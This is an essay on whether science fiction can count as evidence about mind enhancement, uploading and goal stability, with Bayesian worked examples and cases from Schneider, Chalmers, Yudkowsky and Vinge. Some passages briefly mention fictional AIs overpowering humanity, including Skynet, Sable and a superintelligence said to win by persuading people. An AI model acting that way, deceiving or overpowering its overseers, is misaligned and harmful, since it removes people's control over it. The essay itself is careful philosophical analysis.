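# Science fiction as evidence about mind enhancement, uploading and the stability of goals

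## Five ways a story can enter an argument

People with artificially raised intelligence, people copied into computers, and agents that can change their own goals do not yet exist, so philosophers and futurists take many of their examples from science fiction novels and films. They disagree about how strongly a fictional example can support an argument.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, drew on Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) for an article in the *New York Times* in March 2014. In the film, a man called Theodore Twombly falls in love with a computer program called Samantha. In *The Philosophy of ‘Her’*, Schneider (2014) asked whether a nonbiological creature like Samantha could be conscious and, if so, whether human beings might one day upload their own minds to computers and join her. She then imagined Theodore trying to upload his mind. In one case, a machine scans his brain, destroying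 it, and a computer runs a model built from the scan. In another, several computers each receive the model, and in a third, the scan does no damage and the original Theodore survives. She argued that the computer versions are probably not Theodore, because physical objects follow a continuous path through space and do not as a rule occupy several places at once, and that people "can upload only copies of themselves".

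None of these operations takes place in the film. Wiley (2014), in *Response to Susan Schneider's The Philosophy of 'Her'*, still accepts Schneider's account of everything that happens to Theodore, but concludes that he survives it. Wiley argues that a mind is a pattern of information, and that a pattern doesn't need a continuous path. If someone copies a half-played chess game to a second board, neither board has a better claim to be the original game, and he thinks the same is true of Theodore's brain and his upload. We need some vocabulary and one rule of probability to work out what the film contributed to this dispute.

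### Terms

Enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities, or altering mood or character, beyond what health requires. Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019) begins in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design. According to the Library of Congress (2025), it sells "Human Calculator" for mathematical skill, "Zen Garden" for expert meditation and "Hive Mind" for experiencing the inner thoughts of loved ones. The shopper worries about the combined effect of several enhancements. In Schneider's *The Future of the Mind*, a person gets a chip for working memory, years later another that connects to the internet, and then more, until it is unclear whether they are still the same person.

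Mind uploading means running a particular mind on a computer by reproducing the working organisation of its brain. Chalmers (2014) describes three forms in *Mind Uploading*. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the record into a simulation. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches to each neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it, until no biological neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would use very fine imaging to copy a brain and leave it intact, though Chalmers did not expect such a method soon.

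Chalmers splits the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The second question is about personal identity, which is what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Biological theories of identity require the survival of a brain or organism, while psychological theories require psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at different times. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so Theodore would survive as the upload if the scan destroyed his brain, and as the biological man if it did not.

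The remaining terms concern what an agent wants. An agent is anything, human or machine, that acts on goals. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone may want money for a house and the house for their children's comfort. If they want that comfort for no further reason, it is a terminal goal. An agent has goal stability if its terminal goals persist while it learns, grows more capable or modifies itself. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own abilities, beliefs or goals. Schneider's customer is modifying herself, and whether her terminal goals stay the same after the tenth chip is a separate question from whether she survives it.

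### Bayes' rule and what a reader observes

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation ought to change confidence in a claim. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online guide to mathematics, has it in a form that uses odds. For a claim $H$, its denial $\neg H$ and an observation $e$:

$$\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\neg H\mid e)}$$

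$P(e\mid H)$ is the probability of the observation $e$ if the claim $H$ is true. The likelihood ratio is this probability divided by the probability of the observation if the claim is false, and it measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the observation by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Arbital illustrates the rule with a murder. The odds that the killer was Professor Plum rather than Miss Scarlet start at 1 to 2. Investigators then find that the weapon was a lead pipe. Suppose Plum would use a pipe in 60% of his murders and Scarlet in 6% of hers. The pipe is then 10 times as likely if Plum is the killer, so the odds become 10 to 2, or 5 to 1.

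When a story is used as evidence, $e$ is the fact that somebody wrote it, not the events in it. Let $H$ be the claim that uploaded people grow cold towards others, and suppose a reader who gives $H$ a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, comes across a novel in which uploads grow cold. Say the chance that somebody would write such a novel was 95% if $H$ is true and 90% if it is false, since some novelist would probably have thought of the idea either way. The ratio is about 1.06, which raises the probability to 21%. Now suppose the reader had instead watched a real upload grow cold, an observation with a chance of 90% if $H$ is true and 5% if it is false. That ratio is 18, which raises the probability to 82%. These figures are invented, and different ones would change both results, but a reader who treats the novel like the real upload is doing the wrong calculation.

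So a story's existence supports a claim only if the claim's truth would make someone more likely to write that story. This condition is hard to meet for uploads, because no upload has ever existed for a novelist to hear about. The truth of $H$ could have influenced the novel only through something people already knew, perhaps about brains or isolation, that the novelist understood and that also bears on what uploads would be like.

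### The roles

A story can be used in an argument as history, a forecast, a source of hypotheses, a test case or a demonstration of coherence.

Someone who uses a story as *history* reasons from its events as if they had happened, for example, "Samantha felt heartbreak, so a program of her kind can feel." The conclusion would follow if Samantha had existed and felt heartbreak, and if later programs resembled her in the ways that mattered. Hardly anyone would defend this inference once they saw it written out. According to the discussion site LessWrong, its name, "generalization from fictional evidence", dates from a 2003 talk by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. But people can absorb an invented fact without noticing. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) cites an experiment by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues in which people read stories containing information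 the experimenters had made up, and afterwards said they had known it before reading.

Someone who treats a story as a *forecast* is citing its author: "Jonze thought about where software was going and showed people falling in love with it, so we should expect that." The evidence is the author's opinion, and it deserves as much weight as the author's other opinions on the subject. The conclusion follows only if the author meant this feature of the story as a prediction, had grounds for it, and didn't include it because the plot needed it. Authors sometimes deny that they were making a prediction. The Ringer's tenth-anniversary article *How Prophetic Was ‘Her’?* (2023) found the world looking more like Theodore's every week, but it also quoted Jonze from 2013 on the ways technology draws people together or apart: "that's not what this movie is about". He said the film was about intimacy. The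 writer qntm published "Lena", a short story about an uploaded mind, and later a piece saying that "Lena" isn't about uploading. In the MetaFilter thread *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), one reader noted that the site's earlier discussion of the story had dealt almost entirely with hypothetical uploading and barely with present-day reality. Because of these disclaimers, neither Jonze nor qntm can be counted as having predicted the futures they depicted, though the disclaimers don't make those futures any less likely.

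A story used as a *source of hypotheses* supports a much weaker conclusion, that an idea deserves examination. For example, "Borges imagined a library of every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish, so perhaps a system can shuffle symbols without any of them meaning anything to it." The conclusion follows if the reader had not properly considered the idea and something besides the story can test it. The computer engineer Wei Dai calls what the reader gains a fictional insight. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes this use of fiction part of an explicit procedure for finding properties that any generally intelligent system must have. It relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, how someone arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, how they support it. Fiction may suggest a candidate property, but the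 candidate stays on the list only if at least two independent research traditions support it, and fiction does not count as one. Twenty-three of the thirty candidates remained.

That division of labour is sound, but Bakshi's reason for trusting fiction even to prompt ideas is weaker. It rests partly on examples of writers who anticipated later ideas: Borges on symbols and meaning, Ursula Le Guin on how minds represent time, and Satyajit Ray, in his Bengali science fiction, on the stability of meanings. Without a count of the ideas in fiction that led nowhere, these examples cannot show that novels are a better place to look than anywhere else.

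A story becomes a *test case* when someone applies a principle to it and compares the result with their own judgement. Schneider used Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005) to examine the view that a person is an informational pattern and that the medium, flesh or silicon, doesn't affect who the person is. The bioethics review *Mindscan* (2013) explains that in the novel a corporation called Immortex digitally copies a customer's brain and transfers the copy to an artificial body. Ratneshwar, in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, an article about Schneider's collection of the same name, reports two of the difficulties she raised. If persons are patterns, an enhancement that changes the pattern radically might amount to suicide. And if an android carries a duplicate of someone's pattern, it is hard to see how the two remain separate individuals.

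According to the duplication argument, if a person were just a pattern, the customer and the android would be one person, but they are plainly two, so a person is not just a pattern. Immortex need not exist for this argument to succeed. But the principle must actually imply that they are the same person, the story's description of the characters must not presuppose that they are different people, and the reader's judgement must be trustworthy. Philosophers usually run such tests with a thought experiment, a short imagined case built to test a principle or show what a concept implies. In a few sentences, Chalmers imagines that Dave undergoes nondestructive uploading, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave. If so, DigiDave is not Dave, and one may ask why destroying the brain should make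 him Dave. Chalmers presents this as an argument for pessimism about uploading but remains undecided himself. Wiley, discussing nearly the same case, calls the preference for the biological man a prejudice. This use of stories is most open to challenge over whether the reader's judgement can be trusted.

The last role, *demonstration of coherence*, is clearest in a dispute about immortality. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearable for creatures like us. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Janáček opera, who has lived for centuries and finds everything stale. De Smedt and De Cruz compare her with Carlisle Cullen, a vampire surgeon in Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight* novels, who is slightly older than Elina and still enjoys medicine. The two cases have unequal weight because Williams claims that avoiding such boredom is impossible, whereas as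 historical evidence they would cancel out. Elina shows at most that a very long life could be tedious, while Carlisle, if the description of him is consistent, shows that it need not be.

The "if" matters because an author can write that a character is content without working out how he could be. Carlisle has also been content for only a few centuries, and De Smedt and De Cruz themselves ask what happens to the vampires after thousands of years, when they have read every book. The philosopher John Martin Fischer gives part of the missing explanation in his reply to Williams, where he describes a life that mixes friendship, art, study and sensual pleasure so that no single pursuit has to fill eternity. Jack Vance's novel *The Languages of Pao* (1958) leaves out more. In it, a consultant hired by Pao's ruler designs languages that turn their speakers into warriors, engineers or merchants.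 The book contains almost no examples of expressions in these languages, as De Smedt and De Cruz complain, so the reader cannot check whether such a language could exist.

Even a fully consistent story shows only that its events are logically possible. Richard Garfinkle's *Celestial Matters* (1996) works out space travel in great detail for a universe in which Aristotle's physics is true and the celestial spheres get in the way. The story may be free of contradiction, but nobody could make the trip in our universe. Similarly, a good uploading novel can rebut the claim that the idea of a mind in a computer makes no sense, but it can't show that a computer could reproduce what neurons do, which Chalmers treats as a substantive assumption about the brain.

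### How one sentence slides between roles

Suppose someone arguing about whether to allow uploading says, "Uploads would lose their humanity, as in that novel." A listener objects that the novel is made up. The speaker admits this but says the novel shows that it could happen. That is the coherence role, and the listener, who never said it was impossible, agrees. Or the speaker says the possibility is at least worth thinking about, which makes the novel a source of hypotheses, and the listener agrees to that too. A few minutes later the speaker asks why anyone would permit a procedure that strips people of their humanity. The question assumes that uploading would do this, but the listener agreed only that it could, or that the possibility was worth thinking about.

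The speaker may also fall back on the author's credentials ("she was a neuroscientist"), which makes the novel a forecast, to be weighed like any expert's opinion. Or the speaker may describe the uploaded character and ask, "Would you call *that* human?", which makes the novel a test case for the concept of humanity. A firm "no" is evidence about the listener's concept, not about whether real uploads would turn out like the character. Rewriting the sentence with the verb each role allows usually exposes a shift from one role to another: uploads *did* lose their humanity, the author *expects* them to, they *might*, such a being *would count* as having lost it, they *could*.

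Careful writers make this mistake too. In an interview with Nautilus, Schneider summarised her *Times* essay as a conditional: if AIs that seem conscious, like Samantha, are not in fact conscious, then an uploaded mind may not be conscious either. Samantha is only an illustration there, and the conclusion is tentative. Elsewhere in the interview, Schneider says of uploading that "you wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you". Her argument about continuous paths through space bears on the second claim, but the conditional about Samantha doesn't support the first. Wiley's reply makes a similar mistake when it attacks Schneider for announcing that to upload a brain is to forfeit consciousness. Her essay says this would follow if only biological organisms can be conscious, a view she attributes to "some people".

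## Why a plot is weak evidence about the future

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI in conversation, the first reply he heard, more than half the time, named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He explained what he thought was wrong with this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Fictional evidence means the events of an invented story, used as a reason to believe something about the real world. The obvious defence is that nobody claims the film is true, and that its writers have at least thought about the future, so why start again from nothing? Yudkowsky's answer has four premises:

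1. Authors choose events because they suit a story.
2. A plot follows one detailed path and gives no probabilities.
3. A vivid case comes to mind easily, and people then treat it as a precedent.
4. The first story anyone mentions fixes which questions get asked.

### What authors select for

Yudkowsky took his example of selection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and with no successor. That may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. Bostrom called this good-story bias and proposed correcting for it by putting more credence in boring hypotheses and less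 in dramatic ones.

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a more detailed account of such distortions. His post *Biases of Science Fiction* (2006) quotes a list from an essay by John Cramer, a physicist and novelist, in the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology newsletter, *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). Cramer wrote that a good story needs conflict, and that a technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense. The future has to look enough like the present for readers to follow the story. The plot must follow a small group, although real technological revolutions involve thousands of important people. And fictional characters can't be much more intelligent than their author.

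That last constraint greatly affects stories about enhancement. An author whose heroine is ten times as intelligent as any living person can keep her offstage, impair her somehow, or write her as an ordinary clever woman and tell the reader she is more than that. In each case the heroine's limits come from the author, and the reader learns nothing about the limits of enhancement. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had compiled a list of stories about cognitive enhancement was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained about its effects.

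Hanson later extended the criticism to fiction in general. *Biases Of Fiction* draws on advice in a writers' manual that characters should have clearer motives than real people and that accidents shouldn't decide the outcome. Hanson himself adds that stories reward good acts more often than life does. So a character who rewrites her own values will probably do it for a reason the reader can follow, and the consequences will probably fit ordinary morality. Neither is much evidence of what would happen to a real person who did the same.

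Cramer thought science fiction had a poor forecasting record. To his knowledge, no story had predicted AIDS, the end of the iron curtain or Dan Quayle, while novels set after a global nuclear war were hugely popular and no such war had happened. It is a little unfair to count Quayle against science fiction, since nobody else predicted him either. Successes also call for caution. In an essay for the magazine *Locus*, the critic Gary Westfahl attributed the famous ones, such as Jules Verne's submarine, to the law of averages, since a few of many thousands of predictions will come true.

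Westfahl (2009) also proposed correcting for the distortions by finding the errors that spoiled old predictions, rejecting current predictions that repeat them, and expecting something radically different. One of his seven errors is the "Fallacy of Drama", the assumption that big changes come quickly, from one event or one person. In John Taine's novel *The Time Stream* (1930), a woman who wants to marry for love starts a movement that overturns her society's system of genetically assigned marriages. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, Americans really did change their minds about unmarried couples living together, but no such woman started the change.

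The diagnosis is good, but correcting for it can introduce a new error. Westfahl cited Hugo Gernsback's 1920s vision of huge solar power plants, with acres of panels turning to face the sun, as an error of false analogy, and he thought small units on individual buildings made much more sense. Utilities now run solar farms that cover thousands of acres, many of them with panels that turn to face the sun. Knowing that a prediction came from a bad habit of thought removes a reason to believe it, but doesn't supply a reason to believe the opposite. Bostrom's remedy is more modest and has a related gap, because it gives the direction in which to adjust a probability but not the amount. A memory implant that helps somewhat and has no other effect on its owner would make a dull film, so it is probably more likely than filmgoers think, but estimating how much more likely requires neuroscience.

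### One path and ten details

To show what an honest forecast would look like as fiction, Yudkowsky wrote a parody. Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft with the only weapon that works on Space Monsters, which is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read much of this. Characters can be ignorant, but an author has to decide what happened and can't write "I don't know". (A commenter found one exception. Mark Twain ended "A Medieval Romance" by admitting that he couldn't see how to get his heroine out of trouble.)

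Every decision the author makes lowers the probability of the whole. Suppose a novel about brain implants contains ten details about the future, each 80% likely and each independent of the rest. The chance that all ten come true is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. A reader who checks the details one at a time will find each of them plausible and may well feel the same about the novel. The novelist Max Harms connects this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to give a specific, detailed statement more credence than the general one that includes it. He suspects that detail works on us because someone who has dealt with the real thing usually has plenty of it. He also confesses to having told an important stranger at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World. It was true in a science fiction novel he had read a few years earlier.

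The 11% figure assumes that the ten details are independent. If a single invention would bring about all ten, the joint probability could be as high as 80%. The calculation also applies only to someone who relies on the whole plot. A person who takes one claim from a novel, say that uploaded people grow cold towards others, needs only that claim to be true, even if the novel is wrong about the date and the clothes.

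People often accept a story's assumptions all together without noticing. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Take a scenario as specific as *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in capsules, and suppose that it starts at odds of 1 to $2^{100}$. The first 98 bits of evidence bring the odds to 1 to 4, and another eight bring them to 64 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make this scenario worth considering, and someone who starts by asking "Will AIs put us into capsules?" has skipped that step. The 100 and the 98 are only illustrative, but any sufficiently detailed scenario has the same problem.

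A single path can still be useful as one of many random samples. Another commenter pointed out that computer programs for the board game Go did well by playing many random games from a given position to the end and counting the wins. Each game follows one path and states no probabilities, yet together they give a usable estimate. Novels could be used the same way if they were random draws from the possible futures. But the commenter didn't think science fiction was a good sampling method, because authors pick the path they want to write about.

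Serious forecasters also describe single sequences of events. Bostrom ended his paper with a chain of eleven steps, which he called "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". It starts with a warning that evolution doesn't always lead from simple forms of life to more complex ones. Later, uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could be fast. Uploads that spent resources on unproductive "hobbies", including things humans value, would lose ground to uploads that didn't. Without nearly perfect enforcement of property rights, the hobbyists might die out. A society could protect them, for example by taxing everyone else, but societies without such protection would outcompete it unless one agent held authority at the highest level.

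Eleven independent steps at 80% each would have a joint probability of about 9%. But some of Bostrom's steps only draw a distinction or state a condition, and he explicitly leaves open whether such an agent will form. A novelist using the same material would have to decide that by the last chapter. Bostrom also gives a reason for most steps, so a critic who thinks hobbies might be productive can see which step to dispute. A forecasting scenario also has the weakness Yudkowsky found in plots if it leaves out the reasons and the alternatives.

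### Twenty stories that agree

One story may be weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that brain-computer interfaces make people less compassionate, then reads a forecast by a thoughtful author who expects this. If the likelihood ratio is 1.2, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.2 to 9, and the probability rises to about 11.8%.

Now the reader finds nineteen more stories like it and multiplies by 1.2 for each:

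$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.2^{20} \approx 4.26,$$

which is a probability of about 81%. The multiplication is correct if each author reached the conclusion separately. If nineteen of them got it from the first, the answer is still 11.8%. If the twenty stories go back to three independent sources, it is about 16%.

Science fiction writers borrow ideas, so novels that agree may not be independent evidence. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put it, "Science fiction is informed largely by other science fiction". Writers also borrow from non-fiction. Cramer described how novelists had largely ignored nanotechnology until Eric Drexler's non-fiction book *Engines of Creation* came out in 1986, and by 1990 were taking it up at an increasing pace. A reader who counted each of those novels as independent evidence for nanotechnology would mostly have been counting Drexler's ideas again. Twenty novels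 with cold cyborgs are also weaker evidence if the reader never looked for novels with kind ones.

### The Borg

The Borg are villains in *Star Trek*, humanoids with machine implants who share a collective mind. Yudkowsky uses them to explain how people can draw conclusions from a story they don't believe. Someone who sees three zebras forms a category and expects the next striped, horse-shaped animal to be like them. Seeing three Borg on a screen has the same effect. When brain-computer interfaces come up later, the viewer thinks of the Borg and expects people with the interfaces to be cold and uncompassionate, wear black leather and walk with heavy mechanical steps.

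He complains that journalists ask "Will the future contain Borg?" when they should ask how anyone knows that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less nice, though he doesn't accuse them of thinking that *Star Trek* is a prophecy. No one has ever seen a Borg, so the stereotype rests on "literally zero evidence".

The Borg's weight as evidence about implants must be very small, though not quite zero, since by his own account an author's choices can carry some weight. The writers needed frightening enemies and would have made them cold whatever they believed about implants. The viewer has seen many Borg, but they all come from the same invention, so they are a far worse sample than three zebras.

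Yudkowsky compares this kind of reasoning with half-remembered history, because people treat a film's events as if they had happened somewhere else. Viewers of the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yet when he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone of someone citing a nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

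Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, distinguish changes in worry that are based on new evidence from those that are not. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus destroys civilisation by infecting human brains, made people wonder about fungal pandemics without giving them any evidence. A paper documenting such infections in mice would have provided some. Likewise, a study of implant users who had lost empathy would give a reason for concern that another season of *Star Trek* would not.

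Agar and Vilaça also say that the films' hostile AI, Skynet, probably makes people worry too much about superintelligent AI and too little about climate change. Their distinction doesn't establish this. They decline to estimate the risk from such an AI, and without an estimate nobody can say whether the worry is excessive. They also accept that a film about climate change might bring worry closer to its proper level without offering any evidence. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humans after a long struggle, rather than a superintelligence that wins at once. So a film might make people overestimate the chance of a disaster while underestimating how fast it would happen.

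The security technologist Bruce Schneier had a similar worry about novelists who help governments imagine terrorist attacks. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), he argued that far-fetched plots come to mind more easily once someone has thought them up, and that people then overestimate the risk. But he was applying research on software projects, where he says the biases have the reverse effect. Experiments are needed to measure how far stories move readers' estimates.

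### Tunç Blumenthal

Yudkowsky's other example is a mistake of his own, involving Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within decades, an event he called the Singularity. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people miss the Singularity because they are inside bubbles where time stands still, and they come out to find the Earth empty. Those who entered the bubbles later have better technology, and Tunç Blumenthal is the most advanced of them.

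During a discussion about machine intelligence, someone remarked that Vinge didn't seem to think brain-computer interfaces would increase intelligence much, since his character Tunç Blumenthal wasn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. He then realized that he was treating a fictional character as real. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast.

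A later commenter defended the original retort and was partly right. The remark was about what Vinge thought, so the contents of his novel are relevant. If Tunç is weak because he has lost his equipment, his weakness doesn't show that Vinge had a low opinion of the equipment. Either speaker would commit the fallacy by taking the exchange to settle what real interfaces would do.

A few years later, Vinge directly stated the opposite of the opinion inferred from Tunç. *The coming technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists, as one route to the Singularity, computer interfaces so intimate that their users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He could have changed his mind since 1986, but the needs of the novel are enough to explain Tunç. The novelist Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), says that ever since *Marooned in Realtime* Vinge had to think hard about how to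 prevent the Singularity in his fiction, because he wanted to write about recognisable people having adventures. The book is also a murder mystery with an ordinary human detective, who would have little to do if another character were superintelligent. Vinge had good reason to cripple Tunç whatever he thought of interfaces, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even for what Vinge believed.

Other choices by well-informed authors deserve more weight. Readers wondered why the galactic civilisation in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* communicates through something like Usenet, the text-based discussion system of the 1980s. Vinge told Salon (1999) that he had assumed delays and bandwidth roughly like those of the 1980s internet. His reason, which he called "my excuse", was that no one knows whether faster-than-light communication is possible, "much less at what bit rate". According to Hanson's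 *The Economics of Science Fiction*, hard science fiction writers, who try hard to stay realistic, have a loose intellectual community around them that tries to make projections true to our best understanding of the world. A detail that has been through that process is better evidence than one nobody checked. But anyone who knows about networks can assess Vinge's reason, and after that the novel adds very little.

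A plot can also match the future because somebody copied it. Harms mentions Jack Cover, who named the TASER after a fictional hero's electric rifle, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel before he worked on nuclear chain reactions. Such copying gives stories about devices a little predictive value that doesn't depend on their authors' foresight, but it doesn't do the same for most claims about enhancement. An engineer inspired by *Star Trek* may build a brain implant, but the implant's effect on its user's compassion will depend on the brain and the implant.

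### The first story mentioned

Yudkowsky compares choosing an opening example to framing a political debate, where a spokesman for gun owners doesn't want to be introduced as a "shooting freak". Journalists who ask whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* offer only two of a great many possible answers. Starting from *The Matrix* brings up who will win and who ought to win, but leaves out the variety of possible minds and how the outcome depends on starting conditions. Someone who has to start by explaining why users of brain-computer interfaces won't be Borg may never get to what the devices do for memory, or who will own the software.

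People can distrust the first story for this reason without avoiding stories altogether. A commenter on the essay observed that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't met a hundred other versions. Agar and Vilaça likewise want more stories from more places. Agar visited Tonga in 2019 and found people thinking about their future in ways entirely unfamiliar to him, and he and Vilaça ask what apocalypses Tongans might invent that Hollywood has missed. Reading a wide range of stories reduces the influence of any one of them, but it doesn't show how likely each future is, and stories chosen for drama may all leave out the same dull possibility.

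### Where there is no fallacy

A person commits the fallacy by treating a plot as something that happened, or as one of several observed cases. Many arguments mention stories without doing this. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* lists fiction under headings that begin "What if". Under "What if: IA (Intelligence Amplification) occurs", he put his own "Bookworm, Run!", in which experimenters link a chimpanzee to a computer's memory, but he clearly wasn't offering the story as data. Wei Dai's fictional insights also avoid the fallacy, because their support has to come from outside the story.

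The charge also doesn't apply to someone who reasons from a rule given in a story and ignores the plot. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had read Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. She noticed that eating ice cream and climbing rocks can lead to harm, and concluded that robots that followed the law literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells. Her conclusion follows from the wording of the law and doesn't depend on what happens in Asimov's stories.

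Yudkowsky's critics have since made the same objection to him. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. But the critics also say that the stories illustrate theoretical arguments, which they consider vague. If so, the arguments have to be judged without Sable, and illustrating them doesn't make them weaker. The critics would have an example of the fallacy if a reader became more confident because of what Sable did.

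A fictional example can skew readers' judgement even when an author labels it correctly. A commenter asked whether a writer on AI could mention the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, about an AI whose moral programming fails in conditions its designer hadn't foreseen, purely as "one way of how it could happen". Another replied that the example would make the problem clearer but would probably also make it seem more likely, and that it might be worth including if the surrounding analysis was strong. He had faced the same choice in a paper on self-replicating machines that destroy civilisations, where he only credited the novelist Fred Saberhagen with the idea. When he gave a talk on the subject, the reference to fiction had the opposite effect, and some listeners didn't take the question very seriously.

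## What a story can contribute besides evidence

Wei Dai proposed the idea of fictional insight in 2010, in reply to Yudkowsky. He accepted that fiction can't provide much evidence, but argued that it can bring to mind a hypothesis that deserves more than a negligible probability. His example was Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), and he said the insights he gained from it had greatly influenced his life.

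According to the *Vinge, Vernor* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the novel follows several quests across interstellar space for a "Countermeasure" that can destroy a terrible AI, newly awake after five billion years. Wei Dai came away with the ideas that a Singularity was possible, that it could turn out badly, and that better computer security might be one way to improve the odds. He didn't conclude that the AI in the novel existed. A critic later disputed the idea about security, arguing that even if the best experts had a thousand years to redesign every computer, a superintelligent AI would still win by persuading people or designing weapons for them. The critic added that it could have done so in the 1940s, with no other computers to break into. The critic relied on claims about people and computers and didn't mention the Countermeasure.

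The novel's most conspicuous invention, the "Zones of Thought", is a poorer source of hypotheses. The Zones are regions of the galaxy that differ in how much intelligence they allow. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) explains that Vinge invented them to keep the Singularity from making his story incomprehensible. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* calls them a plot device for constraining superintelligence, so, like Tunç Blumenthal's lost hardware, they are poor evidence of what Vinge believed.

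### Insight and limited minds

People consider three or four hypotheses at a time and often leave out the right one, so a novel can help them by bringing another to mind. Wei Dai observed that a reasoner with unlimited computing power, by contrast, would have no use for insight. According to *Against strong bayesianism*, such a reasoner would have to consider every way the universe could be, and the only known way to list them all is to go through every possible computer program. For each program, it would work out how the whole universe would develop up to the latest observation. Nobody could suggest a hypothesis that was missing from this list.

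Wei Dai was responding partly to a puzzle that Alex Flint set out in *When does an insight count as evidence?* Suppose an illness affects one person in a million, and a test for it gives false positives for 1% of healthy people. A friend hears that a patient has tested positive and says the patient probably has the illness. But among a million people tested, there would be about one real case and 10,000 false positives, so the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The friend accepts the correction but says his first answer was reasonable given what he knew. Flint thinks it wasn't, because the friend had all the information and reasoned badly.

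Suppose someone estimates the probability that P = NP, a famous unproved statement in computer science, by asking leading mathematicians. That seems reasonable. But the axioms of mathematics may already settle the question, in which case this person also had all the information and failed to draw the conclusion. Flint asks at what point a missing insight stops being a mistake and becomes excusable ignorance. One commenter answered that an insight gives a person a better method for assigning probabilities, such as using a proof instead of asking experts, and isn't itself evidence.

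A hypothesis prompted by a story also changes probabilities without any new data. Imagine a clinic whose patients, after receiving a memory implant, start seeing less of their friends. A psychologist there gives 50% to the after-effects of surgery, 30% to the illness that led the patients to get the implant, and 20% to friends who find the implant off-putting. Then she reads a story about a woman who remembers every quarrel word for word and can't forgive anyone. It occurs to her that perfect recall might keep old grievances fresh. After thinking over what she knows about memory and resentment, she decides that this explanation deserves 10%. The original three now have to share the remaining 90%:

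$$0.9 \times (50\%,\ 30\%,\ 20\%) = (45\%,\ 27\%,\ 18\%)$$

She has learned nothing new about her patients. Surgery is still five-thirds as probable as illness, and an observation would usually have changed that ratio. Bayes' rule could not have produced the change either, because it multiplies the probabilities she starts with, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. She has repaired her list of hypotheses, which she should have done before applying the rule.

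The repair matters when evidence does arrive. Suppose she finds that the patients avoid old friends but easily make new ones. Say this pattern has an 80% chance if grievances are the cause and a 10% chance under each of the other explanations. On her original list, the finding would have changed nothing, since all three explanations made it equally unlikely. On the repaired list, the probability of the grievance explanation becomes

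$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 0.47.$$

The rise from 10% to 47% comes entirely from the patients. But without the story, she might have looked at the same patients and seen nothing of interest.

The figures are invented, and the first step assumes that the new explanation reduces the probability of each old one by the same proportion. A more careful psychologist would have set aside some probability for causes she hadn't thought of. The 10% would then come from that reserve, and the probabilities of the three original explanations wouldn't change.

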